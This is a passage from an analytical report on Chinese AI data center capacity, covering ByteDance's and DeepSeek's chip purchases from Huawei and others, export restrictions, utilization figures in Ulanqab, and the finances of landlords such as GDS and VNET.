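ByteDance buys chips from more companies than DeepSeek is known to. In late 2025, it reportedly planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. According to TechNode, it planned the purchase because Nvidia's supplies of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, had stopped in April 2025, and because use of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao and its cloud service was growing fast. The planned purchase is about a fifth of ByteDance's 200-billion-yuan budget for 2026 and equals the press estimate for DeepSeek's order.

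Demand rose again in the spring. In early April, Reuters relayed a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's upcoming chips. After V4 came out, all three approached Huawei about new orders, according to people cited in The Manila Times' *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026). By showing that a leading model runs well on Huawei chips, DeepSeek encouraged much richer companies to compete for them, which made its own supply problem worse.

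ByteDance already buys chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer. In June it was discussing buying 50,000 more from Iluvatar CoreX, according to Lv and Chen's industry sources. The talks covered one series for inference and another for training. Having several suppliers protects ByteDance if one runs short and helps it negotiate, but its engineers have to adapt their software to each kind of chip. That work is less of a burden for a company that runs a few models on an enormous scale than for a startup.

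Lv and Chen describe Huawei's chips as ByteDance's foundation for training models and the others as mainly for inference. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Huawei chips for inference rather than training. ByteDance's choice may partly reflect which chips it can get in China, since it has kept its most powerful known training equipment abroad.

That equipment includes 500 Nvidia systems with 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, which the cloud provider Aolani Cloud was to install for ByteDance at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. When The Online Citizen reported the plan in March, Aolani had only about $100 million of hardware in operation. Each B200 has roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so the Malaysian cluster would equal 83,000 to 90,000 H100s, slightly more than DeepSeek would get from 160,000 Huawei chips. At about 130 kW per system, the cluster would need 65 MW before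 counting the wider network, less than a quarter of the power the Huawei chips would need.

### What Washington and Beijing allow

The United States largely prohibits sales of Nvidia's best chips to China without a license. President Trump made an exception for the older H200 in December 2025 and formally approved limited exports on 13 January 2026. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly wanted 400,000 of them, but Chinese customs officials told Nvidia the chips could not enter the country. Later that month Beijing suggested companies could buy some if they gave priority to Chinese chips. US officials were willing to let ByteDance buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted the conditions, and by March it had sold none in China.

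Beijing has also told leading technology companies, including Alibaba, to stop buying Nvidia chips, according to Quartz (2026). The policy guarantees customers for Huawei and its suppliers, but it hurts AI developers as long as Huawei can't make enough chips to replace the Nvidia chips they give up. In November, ServerNews mentioned new bans affecting the H200 but didn't specify which government had imposed them.

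Renting Nvidia chips abroad used to be a legal way around these restrictions. On 19 November 2026, a US rule took effect that requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The effect on ByteDance depends largely on how officials treat chips that are already installed and how readily they grant licenses for new ones. The first 300 MW of its Brazilian campus is still under construction, and a larger second phase is under consideration, according to TechNode. ByteDance would probably need a license to fill either phase with Nvidia chips, and Huawei has few chips of its own to export.

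Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the rule to hurt Chinese AI in the short term but speed up the development of domestic alternatives. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026), *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

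### What the rules do to the value of a Chinese site

The restrictions make data center space in China more valuable, because Chinese chips need more of it. If ByteDance had to replace its Malaysian cluster with 950DTs in China, it would need 170,000 to 200,000 of them and about 300 to 350 MW, roughly five times the power of the Malaysian cluster. Ulanqab has the land and relatively cheap electricity for that, so inefficient chips are less of a handicap there than in Singapore or Shanghai.

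This is an argument for having space in China, whether leased or owned, because Huawei servers in a Chinese landlord's hall are as far beyond the overseas rule as those in a hall that ByteDance owns. Owning would matter more if Huawei's systems needed buildings that landlords don't offer. The 100 kW liquid-cooled cabinet might, since many existing halls can't cool it. But the air-cooled server draws at most 14.5 kW, so a 30 kW rack, which some of Ulanqab's new halls appear to have, could hold two. The 12 kW cabinets in ByteDance's own building plan at Datong are less suitable because they couldn't run even one of these servers at full power.

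A site also keeps its value if the rules change again. If the US and China both allowed Nvidia chips next year, a hall with power and liquid cooling could hold them instead of Huawei chips, with some changes to the pipes and racks. A company would then be better off having bought the building than 160,000 Huawei chips.

### Chips or buildings first?

Chips will probably limit DeepSeek's growth more than construction will, because a good builder can add space faster than Huawei is likely to deliver chips to fill it. If Huawei delivered the whole order evenly over 12 months, DeepSeek would receive about 13,300 chips a month, enough to fill 24 MW of IT capacity, including the network. VNET's campus in the same city grew by 183 MW between July and December 2025, or about 37 MW a month.

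If each of the 1.5 million AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 used as much power as a 950DT, they would fill about 2.7 GW, well under half of the 6.6 GW that Ulanqab alone has approved. Other companies also supply chips, and some of those halls are for ordinary servers, but China as a whole also appears to have more data center capacity planned than AI chips to fill it. ByteDance is reportedly in talks over another 5 to 6 GW. Filling just 5 GW with 950DTs would take about 2.8 million chips, equal to 1.4 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in all of 2028 if it relies on Chinese HBM.

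The counterargument is that a company should have its halls ready early because chips are scarce. Space for DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would cost about 5.8 billion yuan to build. If the buildings last 20 years and financing costs 4% a year, an empty hall of that size costs about 43 million yuan a month. The chips would cost 22 to 40 billion yuan and lose most of their value in five years, so leaving them uninstalled would cost 370 to 670 million yuan a month. One month of that would cost DeepSeek as much as keeping the entire space empty for 8 to 15 months. Huawei may also prefer to supply customers who can install and pay for its chips right away, though there is no public evidence of this.

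This reply is right about the first building but weaker for the rest. DeepSeek has to arrange power before Huawei confirms a delivery date, but chips that arrive over a year or longer don't need 288 MW on the first day. Two months of deliveries would use about 48 MW, slightly more than VNET's first building can supply. Having no powered space when the first cabinets arrived would hurt DeepSeek much more than having too little of its own.

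## Keeping the capacity in use

China has both empty data centers and a shortage of AI computing. Everlyn and colleagues attribute these problems to an industry that developed by serving many small customers instead of a few enormous ones. 和讯网's *4万亿！一个国家级新基建投资周期正在开启* (2026) reports that China's official AI computing capacity in March 2026 was 2.5 times its level a year earlier, yet startups still struggled to rent the chips they wanted.

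### What "empty" can mean

Reports of idle data centers may refer to any of three numbers:

- Vacancy is the share of space that no customer has leased.
- The share of racks in operation counts only racks with working servers. A leased rack can stand empty for months.
- Chip utilization is how much of the installed chips' capacity does useful work.

Suppose a hall has 100 racks. Customers have leased 95 and put servers in 70, and the chips in those servers work 40% of the time. Only 28% of the hall's potential computing gets used. A reporter could truthfully call the hall 5%, 30% or 72% idle, depending on whether they count unleased racks, racks without servers or unused computing.

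Landlords define "utilization" differently. GDS calculates it by dividing the floor area its customers have moved into by the area in service. The result is close to the share of racks in operation, but it does not measure how busy the chips are.

Chip utilization can mean the share of time chips are in use or the share of their theoretical computing capacity they achieve. When Meta trained Llama 3, its chips were busy nearly all the time but performed only about 40% of the calculations they could do in theory, which is a good result. 和讯网 reports 30% to 40% utilization for some companies' own GPU clusters. This probably refers to time in use, since the article attributes the figure to companies buying enough chips for their busiest hours and leaving them idle the rest of the day. By that measure 30% to 40% is poor, but the article gives no source for the figure.

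### Why empty halls don't relieve the shortage

Many older data halls can't power AI servers. Liu Ziyu, who studies data center regions at Guizhou University, notes in 时代周报's *对话刘子瑜* (2026) that the Eastern Data, Western Computing plan began several months before ChatGPT came out. At the time, planners thought of data centers mainly as places to store, back up and retrieve data. A rack from that period might supply 5 kW, half of what a server with eight Nvidia H100s needs.

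The owner of such a hall can combine the power of two racks to run one AI server. A hall with 1,000 racks of 5 kW each has 5 MW, enough for 500 such servers. Half of the racks would then be empty, but the hall would have no power to spare. Counting empty racks therefore overstates the idle usable capacity. Adding power requires new transformers, cables and cooling.

Other halls are in the wrong place or too small. A remote site may have weak network links, and fifty buildings with 2 MW free in each can't replace a 100 MW campus for a training run.

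Some suitable halls still lack chips, which US export controls and Huawei's limited output keep scarce. Others have tenants that are still moving in. Sean (2026) reports in *GDS Q3 2026* that GDS's customers take about 12 months on average to fill their space and start paying in full.

### Ulanqab's 720,000 racks

In late October 2026, Zhang reported in Global Times that Ulanqab had built 720,000 server racks and was operating 460,000 of them, or 64%. The article attributes the figures to local authorities and seems to apply them to the city's main development zone. They probably cover the whole city, because the article also says the zone has 109 signed projects, which other reports give as the citywide total.

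The racks are probably statistical units. Chinese officials often count "standard racks" of 2.5 kW, whatever the size of the physical racks. On that basis, Ulanqab had 1.8 GW of built capacity and 1.15 GW in operation, which is consistent with its electricity use. 财新网's *AI算力的乌兰察布样本* (2026) reports that the city's data industry used 4.0 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, an average of 0.92 GW. At a PUE of 1.2, servers would get about 0.77 GW of that. If the 460,000 racks in operation were physical racks of 30 kW each, they could draw almost 14 GW, more than all the city's power plants produce on average.

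The 260,000 racks not in operation would then be about 650 MW. The ratio doesn't show whether anyone has leased them, because a booming city and an overbuilt one can have the same percentage in use. Suppose a city starts the year with 100 MW, all in use, and opens another 100 MW at an even pace during the year. Every new hall is leased from the day it opens, and its tenant moves in steadily over 12 months. At the end of the year the new halls are half full on average, so 150 of the 200 MW are in use, or 75%. If all the new halls had opened only three months before the count, they would be a quarter full, and the ratio would be 62.5%.

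Data center electricity use in Ulanqab has grown nearly that fast, rising 85% in a year. Its 64% utilization could therefore mean that every hall has a tenant or that a third of the racks have no prospect of one. To tell the difference, an investor would need to know how many of the idle racks have tenants and how long those racks have been idle.

The national average is about 60%, according to 和讯网, which again gives no source. The government's 2024 action plan for data centers aimed for at least 60% by the end of 2025, so the country may have roughly met its target, or the article may be repeating the target. Ulanqab is close to average by this measure, even though its buildings are much newer than those in most places.

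### What landlords report

GDS and VNET publish better figures, but GDS measures floor area and VNET measures power. The September figures come from Sean, and the June figures for GDS come from Pulse 2.0's *GDS Raises Revenue And EBITDA Outlook*.

| Share of capacity that customers were using | GDS | VNET, wholesale only |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2026 | 79.2% | 73.9% |
| End of September 2026 | 81.2% | 70.7% |

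Customers had already committed to most of this unused space. At the end of June, they had committed to 970 MW of VNET's 1,007 MW in service, according to Pulse 2.0. Of the 263 MW not yet in use, 226 MW had a tenant. Only the remaining 37 MW was vacant, less than 4% of the capacity in service, although more than a quarter was unused. GDS's June figures imply that customers had committed to about 92% of its area in service.

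VNET's next quarter was weaker. It opened 120 MW between June and September, but customers moved into only 53 MW, leaving a total of 330 MW unused. At that pace, filling that space would take a year and a half, even if VNET built nothing more. A few large tenants can distort one quarter, but two or three more like it would suggest that customers are short of chips or have booked too much capacity.

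GDS also expects its utilization to fall below 80% again as new halls open, although customers have already signed for 91.3% of the area it has under construction. GDS can still be short of cash because it has to pay for the work in the meantime. In November it said it would do about 12 billion yuan of construction in 2026 but pay only 8.5 billion of it that year, so suppliers will wait for the other 3.5 billion.

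### The case for building more

Daily token use in China rose 300-fold in 18 months, from about 100 billion at the start of 2024 to more than 30 trillion in mid-2025, according to the country's National Data Administration. ByteDance reported that its Doubao models processed 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024, 4 trillion in December 2024 and 50 trillion in December 2025. The Doubao chatbot now has 345 million monthly users, according to SemiAnalysis.

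DeepSeek has repeatedly run short of computing capacity. It stopped accepting new payments from developers for almost three weeks in February 2025 because its servers were overloaded, and in 2026 it blamed a shortage of high-end computing capacity for limits on its V4-Pro service. 财新网's *草原上的数据中心* (2026) reported in August that demand in Ulanqab exceeded supply and that operators there were still expanding.

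The power needed to process all those tokens is harder to estimate. DeepSeek reported that on one day in February 2025 its service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, using an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips. At the same efficiency, Doubao's 50 trillion tokens a day would need about 117,000 H800s, or around 150 MW of IT power. That is about 3% of the nearly 5 GW of data center capacity that ByteDance occupies in China. The real figure is surely higher, because ByteDance needs spare capacity for busy hours and its models also generate video, which takes far more computing. But most of its data center capacity must still be used for other things, such as recommending and storing videos, serving cloud customers and training models.

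ByteDance would need about 37 times its December 2025 traffic to fill another 5.5 GW with text workloads at that efficiency. Doubao's traffic grew more than twelvefold in 2025, and at that rate it would grow 37-fold in about 17 months. AI agents could sustain this growth, because one task can use as many tokens as hundreds of chatbot questions. But such rates rarely last, and better software and chips keep reducing the power needed per token. A large expansion is reasonable given the demand figures, but they are not enough to conclude that ByteDance needs 5 GW rather than 2.

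### The case that China is building too much

SemiAnalysis counts about 20 GW of planned Chinese capacity with delivery dates and another 30 GW of announced projects, on top of the 24 GW already built. The NDRC said in July that investment in the national computing network could reach 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, most of it from companies. At Epoch AI's rate of about 258 billion yuan per gigawatt, including chips, 4 trillion yuan would pay for less than 16 GW. Cheaper chips would allow the same money to pay for more capacity, but many of the announced projects will probably never open, or will open with few AI chips.

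Local governments have reason to promote data centers anyway, because they get investment and construction jobs as soon as work begins, while the owner and its lenders bear most of the loss if a center stays empty. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, describes towns and counties across China competing with major cities for data centers. Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, plans to spend 100 billion yuan on a data and computing park on a barren island by 2030. The article reports that some experts fear overbuilding.

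A private equity investor told Yicai that many of these projects are still essentially rack rental and financial leasing, iNews24 reported in August. In a financial lease, a company buys equipment and recovers the cost from the user over several years, so its profit depends on the gap between the rent and its own borrowing cost. The investor warned that such projects could suffer if they lack stable long-term customers or if other data centers open nearby. Both risks matter in Ulanqab, where a landlord with a ten-year ByteDance lease is much safer than one that started building before finding a tenant.

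Companies that rent out AI servers already have mixed results. By late October 2026, 25 of the 53 listed Chinese companies in the business had published their third-quarter reports, according to 每经网's *算力租赁板块三季报冷暖不一* (2026). Seven had increased their profits for the year so far, two had returned to profit and four had reduced their losses, so the other 12 had presumably done no better than the year before. An analyst quoted in the article partly blamed depreciation of the servers. The results suggest that the shortage of computing does not let every owner charge high prices.

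Big customers are also spending more cash than their businesses generate. In the second quarter of 2026, free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was negative at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the first time on record for all three at once, as their combined capital expenditure more than doubled from a year earlier. They can cover the gap for some time with savings or borrowing, but their orders depend on investors' patience as well as on demand, and a landlord that starts building a hall today needs those orders to keep growing for years.

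Chinese leaders have noticed the risk. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The largest data centers now need national approval. A new state platform also monitors the size and load of more than 900 computing facilities, which should help officials identify idle ones before approving more nearby. But the government is still encouraging construction overall, as the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan forecast shows.

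Ulanqab's own solution is a token-trading platform that would help local data centers sell their computing. Liu compares it to the data exchange that Guizhou set up years earlier, which struggled with too little usable data, weak demand and a shortage of specialists. An exchange can match existing buyers and sellers, but companies like ByteDance have their own sales channels and little need for a city's platform.

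### What empty space costs

Occupancy matters because a data center's owner pays many of its costs whether or not anyone uses the space. Suppose a data center costs 20 million yuan per megawatt to build, lasts 20 years and is financed at 4% a year. Depreciation is then 1 million yuan per megawatt a year and financing 0.8 million. If staff, maintenance and security add 0.3 million, these fixed costs total 2.1 million yuan per megawatt a year. The total excludes electricity for the servers, which depends mostly on use.

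The second row of the table adds AI servers at Epoch AI's rate of about 238 million yuan per megawatt. With a five-year life and the same 4% financing cost, the servers add 57.1 million yuan a year. In this row, occupancy means the share of servers in use.

| Annual fixed cost, million yuan | Per MW built | Per used MW at 90% occupancy | Per used MW at 50% occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building only | 2.1 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
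| Building and AI servers | 59.2 | 65.8 | 118.4 |

The cost per used megawatt rises by 80% in both rows, but the increase is only 1.9 million yuan for the building, compared with almost 53 million with the servers. 虎嗅's *AI进入“重工业时代”* (2026) defines the full cost of a token as the yearly cost of hardware, energy and financing divided by the number of tokens a company can bill for. If half of the chips are idle, the hardware cost per token also nearly doubles.

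### Who would lose the money

A landlord usually loses little on each empty megawatt, but it has few other sources of income. At a rent of 3 million yuan per used megawatt, excluding electricity, the landlord in the example breaks even at 70% occupancy. At 90% it earns 0.6 million yuan a year for each megawatt it has built, and at 50% it loses the same amount. If price competition pushed the rent down to 2.5 million yuan, it would need 84% occupancy to break even. Less than 84% of VNET's and GDS's capacity was in use in September, although tenants may pay for some space before they use it, and neither landlord's costs exactly match the example.

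Slow filling of new data center capacity is already affecting results at VNET and GDS. VNET's gross margin fell from 22.5% to 18.2% in the second quarter, mainly because of depreciation on new capacity. GDS made a small loss in the third quarter although its revenue rose 10%, and its shares had fallen nearly 60% in 2026 by late November, according to METROHK's *萬國數據季度轉盈為虧，蝕550萬* (2026).

ByteDance can fill spare space with its own work. If Doubao grows more slowly than planned, the servers can train models, make videos or serve its cloud customers. It could also afford to leave some space empty. If it leased 5.5 GW in Ulanqab at 3 million yuan per megawatt a year and used only half, it would waste about 8.3 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) a year in rent. That is around 3% of its 2026 profit if the second half of the year is like the first. Its bigger risk is buying too many chips, and it could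 avoid much of that risk by ordering them only when it needs them.

DeepSeek's efficient software lowers its costs and helps it win customers, but it also means DeepSeek needs many more of them to fill a large site. The 160,000 Huawei chips it reportedly wants match the arithmetic speed of about 65,000 to 80,000 H100s. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported in 2025, they could process 28 to 34 trillion tokens a day, about 40 times its traffic in February of that year. A gigawatt of the same chips could process roughly 100 to 120 trillion a day, at least double what ByteDance reported for Doubao at the end of 2025. DeepSeek's newer models may need more computing per token, and its software may run less efficiently on Huawei chips, so actual capacity could be much lower.

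DeepSeek also releases its main models openly, so other companies can run them in their own data centers. Its models could therefore become very popular without bringing much traffic to a DeepSeek campus. Low token prices attract new uses but bring in less money to pay for the buildings.

DeepSeek can reduce its losses from idle chips by using them for research. In 2025 it reported moving servers from its public service to training and research at night, when fewer people were using the service. This would be harder in Ulanqab if the Huawei chips there are suitable only for inference. If half of the reported order stood idle, the unused chips would lose 2.2 to 4 billion yuan in value a year, depending on their price. That is 4% to 8% of what DeepSeek raised in June. The company could survive leaving half of a first phase of that size idle, but probably not half of a full gigawatt.

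### If ByteDance built for itself

ByteDance's existing leases would protect its landlords at first. A tenant with a multi-year lease can't simply leave when its own building opens, so landlords would see new orders fall before they lost any current rent.

A modest move toward ownership would do landlords limited harm. GDS and VNET signed 1.3 GW of wholesale orders in the first half of 2026, but SemiAnalysis estimates that the two won barely a third of the orders from ByteDance and Alibaba between 2024 and September 2026. If ByteDance built 1 GW that it would otherwise have leased, and a third of that would have gone to GDS and VNET, they would lose about 330 MW, or a quarter of their orders for that half-year. Landlords with no US listing would lose the rest, and outsiders know much less about their debt.

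VNET would be more exposed than this average suggests. ByteDance's reported order in early 2026 made up more than half of the wholesale capacity VNET had sold that year by August. VNET also has land and other resources for more than 4 GW in total, nearly four times what it has in service. Filling that much space without ByteDance would be difficult.

ByteDance could also bring rents down without building much. Landlords would have to take it seriously once it had shown that it could deliver its own halls on time and on budget. Its data center near Datong and the testing program it announced in June may help it show this. In the example above, a company that owned a full building would pay 2.1 million yuan per megawatt a year, compared with 3 million in rent. ByteDance could use that gap to demand lower rent on every new lease and renewal, and smaller customers would probably ask for the same.

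Lower rents would make it harder for landlords to raise money. On 18 November VNET added a Ulanqab data center valued at 2.34 billion yuan to a property fund for institutional investors, according to 财新网's *世纪互联完成国内算力基础设施机构间REITs首次扩募 新增资产估值23.41亿元* (2026). VNET wants to use cash from finished buildings to pay for new ones. Investors value a data center by the rent they expect from it, so they would pay less if they thought a big tenant might leave when its lease ended. VNET would then have to borrow more or build less.

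Some landlords could adapt by building for ByteDance instead of renting to it. They have land, grid connections and experienced crews, and ByteDance could pay them to construct a campus and run it. They would need less capital and avoid the risk of empty halls, but would give up years of rent. Landlords that had already built halls for a customer that never signed would be in the most trouble. In Ulanqab, they would be competing with their neighbors for new tenants.
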